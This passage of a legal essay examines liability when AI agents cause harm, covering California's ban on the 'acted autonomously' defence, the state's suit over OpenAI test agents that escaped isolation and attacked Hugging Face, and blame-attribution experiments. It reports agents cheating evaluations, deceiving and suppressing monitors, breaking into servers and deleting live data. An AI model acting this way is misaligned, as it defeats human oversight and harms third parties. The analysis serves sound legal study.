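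The formula is convenient because readers already know roughly what theft and murder are, but it still depends on mental states. Killing someone may be murder, manslaughter or no crime at all, depending largely on the killer's state of mind. Applying the formula therefore means imagining a human who did the same thing and deciding what that human knew and intended. This seems easy for the wholesaler's agent, since a person who tries one password after another on a stranger's server almost certainly knows that they lack permission. It is harder for the Anthropic models that had been told they were in a simulation, because a human who had been told the same thing might have committed no crime.

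This vagueness does little harm in California's statute, because the comparison helps define risks a developer must assess and reduce. A developer can plan for conduct that looks like theft without settling whether it would meet every element of the offence. A court ordering compensation under the same words would need more precision. A drafter could provide it by specifying what the imaginary human knows, for instance all the information available to the agent.

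A legislature could also make liability depend on what the developer or deployer intended. This rule would require intent from someone who can have it, and it would cover a person who builds an agent to steal. It would also protect companies when other people misuse their general-purpose products. But it would not cover the cases that worried Ohm. The wholesaler and the developer both intended to produce market research, so neither would be liable for the intrusion, however careless they had been.

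### Who pays for the same intrusion

The table applies each approach to the rival's $400,000 loss. It leaves out other claims the rival might bring, such as ordinary negligence.

| Approach | What the rival would have to prove | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| The CFAA today | A person intentionally accessed the server | Probably nobody |
| Artificial intentionality (Gervais and Nay) | The agent acted purposefully while doing the wholesaler's task | The wholesaler, in a tort claim |
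| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | Someone behind the agent failed to take reasonable care | The wholesaler, and the developer if a warning was not enough |
| Operational Agency (Mukherjee and Chang) | Fault under an existing rule, with the agent's conduct as evidence | The wholesaler and developer, in proportion to their fault |
| Recklessness (the Hawley-Murphy bill) | The defendant knew of the risk and ignored it | Possibly the developer |
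| A test of the developer's or deployer's intent | One of them meant the agent to break in | Nobody |
| "If committed by a human", as a duty to assess risks | Nothing, because the duty does not itself compensate victims | Nobody |
| Strict liability (Ohm's proposal) | Serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Nobody, because the loss was only financial |

Artificial intentionality would probably give the rival its simplest claim against the wholesaler, because the rival would not have to prove that the manager was careless. But the wholesaler could reply that guessing passwords was outside the agent's task. Gervais and Nay would answer that a broad instruction creates a broad task, and that whoever gives an agent so much discretion should bear the risk. That is a sound reason to make the wholesaler pay, but it does not depend on intent. It would apply equally if the agent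 had entered the server through a software fault, with nothing resembling a purpose.

The recklessness rule requires awareness of the risk, so it is oddly easier to use against the developer than against the manager. The developer tested its model, found the problem and published a warning, while the manager read none of the documentation and did not know of the risk. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge, and Gervais and Nay think this could apply to companies that refuse to test an opaque system. But the manager was too busy to read the documentation, and was not avoiding it to stay ignorant.

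Under an objective standard, ignorance would not excuse the manager, because a reasonable person would probably read the safety documentation before letting an agent act on the internet for two weeks. The developer would also have less reason to avoid testing, since failing to test can itself be careless. The standard would not help the rival if both companies had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent had still gained access. The rival would then recover its $400,000 only under a strict liability rule that covered financial loss, and such a rule would be wider than the one Ohm proposed.

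## "It acted on its own" as a defence and as an accusation

When an AI agent causes harm that no human intended, the company behind it may say that the agent acted on its own. In a civil lawsuit, this is an argument about causation. The company can admit that it was careless and that the harm would not have happened without its carelessness, but still argue that the agent's independent choice was a superseding cause, which would relieve the company of liability.

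The argument borrows from cases about people. Suppose a decorator carelessly leaves a client's front door unlocked and a burglar walks in. A court has to decide whether the burglar's free choice to steal breaks the chain of causation between the decorator's carelessness and the theft. It probably doesn't, because people lock doors to prevent burglary. An AI agent is a poor match for the burglar, because a company starts its agent and gives it a task, whereas the decorator did not send the burglar. The client can also sue the burglar if the police find him, but nobody can sue the agent.

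California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own since 1 January 2026, when Assembly Bill 316 took effect as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, calls the measure "largely preemptive" because nobody had tested the defence in court. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) adds that the defence would probably have failed anyway.

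The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions only one attempt to use the defence that an AI acted on its own, which is Air Canada's supposed claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, has a better example of the attitude that worried the sponsors. After a chatbot urged a user to commit suicide, its maker, Glimpse AI, declined to act and described moderation as "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts". Glimpse AI was replying to a complaint, not making a legal defence, but a company that says this to the public might well argue it in court.

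### What defendants may not argue

Subsection (b) covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. "Used" is broad enough to cover both the organisation that deploys a system and the person who gives it a task. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as introduced that January, covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI. Legislators had added "modified" by the end of April, which helps cover a company that retrains someone else's model and might otherwise say that it developed nothing.

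Suppose a car rental firm that lost its bookings in the PocketOS deletion sued in California. The subsection would cover PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Anthropic. It would probably not cover Railway, the cloud provider whose system deleted the data without asking for confirmation, because Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent. Railway could still argue that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation, though a court might well reject that argument.

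The rule applies in "an action", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took to mean any civil lawsuit. It does not apply to criminal prosecutions. It takes effect as soon as the plaintiff alleges that the AI caused harm.

The central clause concerns the claim that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under its first half, a judge or jury cannot accept this claim as a defence. Its second half bars the defendant's lawyers from making the claim at all. The Children's Advocacy Institute expected this to spare the parties motions, disputes over documents and appeals about an undecided question.

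This operative wording is agentive because it presents the AI as something that can cause harm autonomously. The committee described AI systems in instrumental terms, writing that they "are not responsible actors" and are "tools used by human beings". The two descriptions are compatible because legislators had to describe the argument to forbid it. But they left "autonomously" undefined, so a defendant may still argue that the AI caused the harm without acting autonomously, because it did exactly what a user told it to do. Colorado's 2026 law and UNCITRAL's Model Law avoid this uncertainty by providing that the use of an automated system is no excuse, whether or not it acted autonomously.

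### Why the Senate added subsection (c)

TechNet, an association of technology executives, feared that the bill would create strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that it did not alter the basis for liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then made a narrower objection. They understood the bill's aim, but worried that a court might use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. (Comparative fault is the division of responsibility among everyone who contributed to a harm.)

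In June 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present relevant evidence. But it said this only in a committee analysis, which does not bind judges.

On 2 September the Senate added subsection (c) to the bill, under which a defendant may present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". TechNet and the Chamber had listed the same three subjects, which is good evidence that the amendment was a response to them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), published the next day, describes the change as a clarification and includes the objection.

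The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had "removed opposition". The votes are consistent with this. The Assembly had passed the earlier version 70 to 1, and the amended version passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The table applies the finished statute to a claim by the car rental firm against PocketOS.

| What PocketOS might argue | May it argue this? |
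|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the data by itself, so PocketOS did not cause the loss | No |
| Nobody could have expected an agent in a test copy to reach the live data | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The bookings had disappeared before the deletion | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| Railway should have required confirmation | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault |
| The agent itself was 40 per cent to blame | Probably not |
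| PocketOS took reasonable care | Yes, because the firm has to prove carelessness |

The fifth argument depends on the word "entity". A lawyer might say that the agent is an entity and ask the jury to assign it a share of the fault. A court should not allow this, because it would let PocketOS shift part of the blame to the agent's autonomous conduct, and the agent could not pay its share.

### Calling the conduct unforeseeable

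The first two arguments in the table are very similar. A lawyer who may not say that the agent made its own choice can call an expert to testify that no agent had ever behaved this way in a test. The California Legislature's papers are inconsistent about whether this is allowed. Staff wrote that AI's autonomy might lead defendants "to argue it acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". That sentence predates the amendments and remains in the final analysis, although subsection (c) now expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. A judge should follow the statute rather than the analysis, and defendants could also quote the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which wrote that autonomous systems can behave in ways "not foreseeable to developers or deployers".

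The two arguments still require different evidence. A defendant who says that an agent acted autonomously needs only to point out that it was an AI agent. But the defendant needs evidence about people to argue that the agent's conduct was unforeseeable, such as what tests they ran and what they knew about similar systems. The plaintiff can then answer with the developer's own test results.

The plaintiff also only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact act. The committee's analysis gives the example of a system that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was developing. The system taught itself to play a boat-racing game, with the goal of scoring points, and found that it could score more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. Probably nobody would have predicted the burning boat, but anyone who has heard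 the story can predict that a system rewarded for points may collect them in a way its designers did not want. In a lawsuit, the defendant will therefore describe the event as narrowly as possible, and the plaintiff will describe it broadly.

Staff tested the bill on an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., that makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips recommended tests of how the software responds to construction zones. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and seriously injures a pedestrian. XYZ can't defend itself by saying the software "decided" to accelerate, and it can't plausibly call a road closure unforeseeable, so the pedestrian should win.

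Now suppose that XYZ had tested the software on thousands of road closures, that the software had stopped every time, and that nobody can explain why it accelerated this time. XYZ still can't blame the software. But it can argue that it was careful and had no reason to expect the failure, and that argument would probably defeat a negligence claim. The pedestrian would be no better off than before the statute. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

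The statute therefore changes the result only if the defendant was careless, the kind of harm was foreseeable, and a court would otherwise have treated the agent's choice as a superseding cause. Few courts would have done so in 2025, but more might when an agent has worked alone for three weeks, because its choices then look more like the burglar's. The reform is modest, but legislators were probably right to settle the question before a sympathetic case arose.

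Two related questions were left open. The committee asked whether owners of "rogue AI" would claim that it had in effect acted outside its job, as an employer might when resisting vicarious liability. That claim is hard to distinguish from saying that the AI acted autonomously, so a court would probably reject it. The committee also asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, apply when an AI causes the harm. A company whose chatbot deceived a customer can still say that no human at the company meant to deceive anyone. Section 1714.46 does not prevent this, because the company would be denying part of the plaintiff's case rather than blaming the chatbot.

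### Andrew Ferguson and the tool comparison

When FTC chair Andrew Ferguson compared AI agents to tools at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he was attacking language that shields companies. Two years earlier he had used a similar idea to protect a developer. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, the FTC had penalised Rytr because customers could use its AI writing tool to generate fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency should not penalise the developer of a multipurpose tool just because other people might use it to deceive. By the end of 2025 the FTC, with Ferguson in charge, had cancelled its order against Rytr.

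The two positions are consistent, because calling something a tool directs attention to whoever is using it. Rytr's customers would have been the ones posting fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was itself the developer, deployer and user of the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Comparing an agent to a tool is much less helpful when a developer, an employer and an employee have each influenced what the agent did.

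Within a week of Ferguson's remarks, press reports said that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it reportedly concerned safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. CBS News reported in October that the investigation had begun in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), so the remarks did not prompt it.

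Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would show what precautions a company had taken and make it hard for a careless company to blame the agent. Brinsa argues that the word "rogue" may describe an alarming incident but does not explain how the system acquired the power to cause harm.

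### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on these models reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

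In statements quoted by City & State PA (2026), OpenAI described the event in terms of what the models inferred, knew and wanted, without identifying who had set up the test. It wrote that the models "inferred" that Hugging Face might host useful material. "Knowing this", the model looked for secret information "that it could use to cheat the evaluation".

State attorneys general instead attributed the conduct to the company. Their letter to OpenAI, which City & State PA also quotes, refers to "OpenAI's unprecedented and alarming misconduct". Their coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

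### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, roughly a danger or interference that affects the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. For these claims, he does not have to prove that a human intended the Hugging Face break-in, which hacking law would require.

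Bonta rejects what he calls "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Accordingly, after writing in the complaint that agents "launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face", he calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" in the next sentence.

He nevertheless attributes intentions to the models as freely as OpenAI did. In a passage that Boone quotes, he accuses OpenAI of developing models that "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He uses these descriptions of the models to support the claim that the company knew of the danger. If OpenAI knew that its models tried to deceive monitors, it had reason not to rely on monitoring alone, and it would have misled people by assuring them that its monitoring was robust. Other developers may have the same problem. Johnson (2026), in *California sues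 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

In the complaint, Bonta writes that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture. Both claims can be true, by the same distinction as in the boat race. OpenAI may have been unable to predict which system its agents would enter, or how, and still have had good reason to expect that they would enter some system without permission.

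To prove this, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI knew before the attack. Its most important allegation is that, in the weeks before it, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. The difference between the two verbs matters because a company that ignored a warning knew about the danger, while one that missed it may only have been careless.

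OpenAI has also told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the state's press release has "at least 80".) Only incidents that came before the attack could have warned OpenAI about it, and the total doesn't show how many did. Other evidence in the complaint dates from after the attack. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These reports can't prove what the company knew in July, but they support Bonta's request for an order to prevent future harm.

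### "Misaligned model activity"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had worked to understand and address "misaligned model activity", including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework for identifying when agents act in ways that do not match the company's instructions or goals.

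Pusateri's phrase has no verb, so it presents neither the agents as rebels nor OpenAI as an attacker. But "misaligned" implies a gap between what the company wanted and what its models did, which supports a denial that OpenAI intended the attack. It helps OpenAI less on foreseeability, because a company that has a name for a type of behaviour, and a framework for detecting it, expects to see it again. This inference is weaker for July if OpenAI developed the framework only afterwards. The remark about other labs suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but also that the danger was well known in the industry.

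The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. The test records from before July would show whether the models had already behaved like this and who at OpenAI knew.

Section 1714.46 may prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents in this case, because OpenAI both developed and used them. But the section applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", which here is the People of California. OpenAI could argue that the attack harmed Hugging Face, not the People. Bonta could reply that a public nuisance harms the public by definition, and that he is suing over a continuing danger as well as one attack. If the section does apply, OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the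 intrusion. The state would respond with the evidence that OpenAI's models cheat and deceive.

### Independence and known tendencies

Describing an AI system as an agent tends to excuse a company when it makes the harmful act look independent, and to incriminate the company when it describes a tendency the company already knew about. In a press statement after an attack, "the agents cheated" suggests that the agents broke the company's rules like disobedient employees, but in a test report from before the attack, the same sentence is a warning to the company. The Children's Advocacy Institute wrote that a negligent owner can't shift the blame for a bite to the dog. An owner who said "he bites" before the attack has also made the victim's case much easier, because the statement shows that the owner knew about the danger.

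The choice of verb also affects how many earlier incidents count as warnings. Suppose OpenAI's test records showed a model changing a file that contained its own score. If a witness calls this "editing a file", it seems to have little to do with breaking into another company's servers. If the witness calls it "cheating", both acts seem to be forbidden ways to get a better result, so the first looks like a warning of the second.

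A court should not decide the matter based on either description. It could ask an expert whether models that change their scores in tests are also more likely to break out of the test environment. If they are, "cheat" describes a real pattern, and OpenAI should have taken the edited file seriously. If they are not, the word wrongly suggests that the two failures are related.

Developers may respond by making their test reports less frank. An engineer who has seen "deceive" quoted in a lawsuit may write "produced an inaccurate status message" next time, and a manager who reads that may not realise how serious the problem is. Courts can reduce this incentive by examining what the model did and who knew about it, so that a bland report gives the company no advantage.

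### What the agents' motives could prove

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the intrusion. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI referred to secret information that could help the model "cheat the evaluation", which could cover either motive.

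The agents are not defendants, so the state does not have to prove why they did anything. Their apparent motive wouldn't make the intrusion any less serious either, just as breaking into a school is no less serious when a student does it to read the marking scheme rather than to steal the answers.

The agents' motive could still be useful evidence on causation. OpenAI set the task, and if the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how the task was scored, the attack arose from the test. OpenAI would then have difficulty presenting the attack as an independent event that relieves it of responsibility. If the agents had been mining cryptocurrency instead, their conduct would have had less to do with the test.

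METR's finding is also relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable. Developers have known at least since the boat-racing game that AI systems look for unintended ways to score well, so an attack aimed at the scoring is easier to foresee than one unrelated to the test. OpenAI could answer that, although AI systems commonly pursue high scores, an attack on another company by hundreds of agents is unusual. The state would then need evidence that the models had already taken unauthorised steps outside the test environment, which is why the alleged signs in the preceding weeks matter.

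The finding has limits as evidence. METR published it after the attack, so it can't by itself prove what OpenAI knew beforehand, and some of the 700 agents may have had other aims. A court would also want to know how METR identified the motive. If METR relied on what the agents wrote while they worked, the state would be asking the court to trust the written reasoning of models it accuses of deceiving their monitors. Bonta would have a stronger case with evidence of what the agents did, such as which files they searched for and how they used the information.

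## Whether wording changes whom people blame

Andrew Ferguson complains that human-like descriptions of AI agents shield companies, which is partly a claim about how readers assign blame. If he is right, a juror who reads "the agent deleted the data" should blame the company less than one who reads "the company deleted the data with an AI agent". Experiments can test this. In their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues cover 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human-like. They argue that companies could use such language to avoid blame, but they offer no data for this and write that controlled research is still needed.

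"The agent deleted the data" leaves out the company and names a machine instead. An event may look like bad luck when no person is mentioned, but here readers can blame the machine.

### Leaving the person out

Before AI agents were common, psychologists studied sentences that leave out the person who acted. In *How much for a transitive?* (the journal version is *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*), Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In the agentive account, a diner called Mrs Smith stood up and "flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle", then toppled the candle and ignited the tablecloth. In the other account, "her napkin flopped", the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Mrs Smith appears in both accounts, which use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

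In a second experiment, the students also learned how much blame an independent panel had given her. A third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some participants read that he "tore part of the bodice", while others read that "part of the bodice tore".

| What participants judged | Agentive account | Non-agentive account |
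|---|---|---|
| Mrs Smith's blame, from 1 to 7 (236 students) | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Her payment towards $1,500 of damage (same students) | $935 | $689 |
| Her payment when a panel had already rated her blame (179 students) | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame (589 people online) | 39% | 30% |
| The fine he should pay (same people, minus eight extreme answers) | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The differences in the first experiment are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The wording of the Timberlake account mattered even to people who watched the video. But information about fault mattered more than wording in the second experiment, where raising the panel's rating from low to high added about $549 to Mrs Smith's bill and the agentive account added $153.

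*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated both fire experiments and found the same results among English speakers in the United States. Croatian students who read the story in Croatian showed a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* extended this work to several accidents and found an effect on blame for only some of them and on penalties for none. The English result is therefore fairly reliable, but it may not hold in a German or Chinese court.

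It is less clear why the wording matters. As Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge, a reader may take the choice of verb as a hint. Someone who writes "she toppled the candle" probably thinks Mrs Smith was clumsy, and a reader who trusts the writer can reasonably blame Mrs Smith more. Jurors have less reason to trust a lawyer's verbs, because they know which side the lawyer represents.

Trial records can't settle whether wording changes whom people blame. At London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913, 76 per cent of cases with "broke it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict, against 70 per cent of those with "it broke", but witnesses may have used agentive verbs because the defendant was guilty. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people who watched an event and thought it intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs. *Assessing Cognitive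 Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, has the same difficulty. Its data are more than 22,000 forum posts in which people described a conflict and asked who was in the wrong. Posters' use of the passive voice about themselves differed with the verdict they received, but their behaviour presumably differed too.

In 2008 opponents of the ballot title "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry" asked a California court to change it. The judge refused, finding "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". The fire experiments suggest that the judge was too confident, at least about accounts of an accident.

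### Putting a machine in the person's place

When the account left Timberlake out, participants attributed more of the incident to chance, and Jackson's share of the blame did not change. A sentence about an AI agent names another possible culprit, so readers could blame the AI instead of chance.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether wording changes whom people hold responsible. They used a story based on a portrait that Christie's advertised as "created by an artificial intelligence" and sold for $432,500 in 2018. The art collective that had selected and printed the portrait received all the money, although it had apparently reused a programmer's code. Some participants read about an AI tool that an artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted by itself. The story ended with either a lucrative sale or a fine for breaking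 copyright law. Participants rated how responsible everyone was and divided the $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

When the story presented the AI as an agent, participants held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the artist less. The reported statistics imply about 320 participants and differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The effect on the division of money was larger, with the artist's share falling by about 0.6 standard deviations and the technologist's rising by about 0.5. The shares of the curator who chose the picture and of the people who supplied the training images did not clearly change.

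The artist roughly corresponds to a user or deployer, and the technologist to a developer. If the result also holds for accidents, describing the PocketOS deletion as the agent's own act would help PocketOS but harm Anthropic and Cursor's maker. Ferguson's claim would then be right about companies that use agents but not about those that build them.

But Epstein and colleagues point out that their agent story both used human-like language and described an AI that did more by itself. Participants may have blamed the artist less because the artist had done less.

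In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions that differed only in language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The edits resemble those that Brookings recommends to lawmakers. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for harms such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies. Hou and colleagues analysed 815 responses, including 97 from people who instead read alarming articles about AI.

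The wording made almost no difference. The average rankings of all three moved by similar amounts in both versions, differing by less than a tenth of a place. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the results were six to seven times as likely if wording had no effect on responsibility as if it had the kind of effect they had specified in advance. Some results for the individual technologies were inconclusive.

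This is good evidence that reading a few pages describing AI in human terms does not quickly change whom people hold responsible. It is weaker evidence about courtrooms, because Hou and colleagues reworded the background reading but not the accounts of harm. For a juror, reading articles about models that "think" is different from hearing a witness say that this agent decided to delete this database. The measure may also have been too coarse. Participants could not rank parties equally, so someone who still blamed the developer most, but by a smaller margin, would have given the same ranking as before. Even the alarming articles, which made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, did not clearly change the rankings.

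Freire and colleagues make a related argument from grammar. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker, which may encourage readers to treat it as one. They accept that this may not cause anthropomorphism on its own, and Hou and colleagues' results support that caution. Calling a system a tool may not have much effect either. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants assigned an AI assistant some responsibility, although they mostly described it afterwards as a tool.

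### Changing what the system does

People respond much more strongly when the AI's conduct changes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave roughly 160 British and American participants a scenario in which an AI had hacked bank accounts, and varied who had chosen to do this. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

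| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Blame for the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method. Blame for Mrs Smith differed by only about 14 per cent of the scale between the two accounts of the fire, though the comparison across studies is rough. The larger change is also easier to justify, since a person who orders a crime deserves more blame than one who asks for money and whose AI commits a crime to get it. The sentence "The AI decided to hack the bank" can therefore be useful, because jurors who learn from it that nobody ordered the hacking should blame the user less. The wording is a problem only if it changes the verdict of jurors who already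 know who ordered what.

In another experiment with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored a test that revealed the danger or failed to run one. Participants gave the developer about 78 points of blame when the user had ordered the hacking and 82 when the AI had chosen it, not a significant difference. So the AI's autonomy did not reduce the blame on a careless developer. The developer's presence lowered ratings of the user but barely affected those of the AI. Carro and Lagnado did not include a careful developer, whose lawyers would have the most to gain from saying that the AI acted alone.

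In another version, an AI gave the order to hack and a human carried it out. The human received 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that carried out the same order from a human. People apparently blame an AI less for following orders than they would an employee.

Carro and Lagnado's last experiment is closer to a test of wording. They split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that executed it. The user still asked only for money, but received 28 points of blame, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment with a single AI. A more technical account, of the kind Osmond and Jego prefer, might therefore lead readers to blame people less, because it describes more parts of the system that they could blame instead. This inference is tentative because the two groups took part in different experiments and the longer story also described what the tool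 could access.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants mostly blamed users equally for harmful text, whether the users had a standard language model or one trained on their own writing. British participants blamed people more for using any language model than for using none, so using AI does not always excuse the user.

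### What mock jurors do when they can't blame the AI

A real jury cannot order an AI system to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the blame that people would otherwise give the AI. They taught 199 Americans a simplified legal test of fault and asked each to judge two of four accidents. In one, which resembles the PocketOS case, a restaurant owner who shares a server with an electronics shop asks an AI to fix his slow website. The AI deletes old data to free up space, but most of the data belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000.

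Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and put no separate blame on the company, saying it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is the reasoning that worries Ferguson. Other participants gave the AI a share of the fault but insisted that the company controlled what the AI could do.

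Nguyen and colleagues then told all the participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants had divided the blame identically in a case where an AI leaked an author's manuscript, giving the AI 15 per cent, but they reassigned that share very differently.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
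| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
| The third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share of the blame. This figure includes people who increased everyone else's share in proportion, as American courts often do when one defendant can't pay. If proportional scaling counts as neutral, the figure falls to 27 per cent. The lower figure is the better measure of unfairness to victims and users, unless one thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee.

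Where courts reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, the last answer in the table would cost the author up to $15,000 of a $100,000 loss. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI might not prevent this, because a juror who accepts that the AI can't be at fault may still find the victim careless.

Some participants may simply have changed their minds between the two answers. Nguyen and colleagues could not rule this out, because they had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list. They also did not test different wordings of the same story, though the wording differed between stories. Everyone who judged the deletion read that the AI "assumed" the old data was irrelevant and deleted it without asking, and 37 per cent of the answers gave the AI some fault. A story about a faked kidnapping introduced the AI as a "tool", and only 16 per cent of the answers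 gave it some fault. The contrast is suggestive, but the facts also differed, since the kidnapping story gave no evidence that the scammer had used the AI's recording.

Participants who thought the AI systems they use every day could plan or feel were only slightly more likely to blame the AI in the stories, with correlations of about 0.1.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, who read short texts and gave their answers alone. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to a trial, but their jurors heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. None of these experiments tested judges, who have more practice at ignoring partisan language but may still be influenced by it.

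A better experiment would use a single case, such as a coding agent that deletes a rental firm's bookings. Every participant would see a log of instructions, permissions and commands, so that they could not learn any new facts from the wording. For half of them, the log would show that the user ordered the deletion, and for the other half, that the agent chose it. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign participants to read that the agent deleted the bookings, that the company deleted them with its agent, or that the bookings disappeared. This would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who actually chose the deletion.

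Participants would then deliberate in groups of six and divide the fault among the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the deployer, the user and the rental firm, before setting damages. Some groups would hear only one side's description, and others would hear both sides argue over which verbs to use. Half would receive an instruction based on California's statute. A separate sample of judges would decide the same case and give written reasons.

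Asking jurors whether the wording had influenced them would not be enough to find out whether it had. In a later stage of Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a few participants changed their percentages after learning how these affected the payout, and those who explained the change usually cited the facts of the case rather than the money. Jurors influenced by a verb might also cite the facts.

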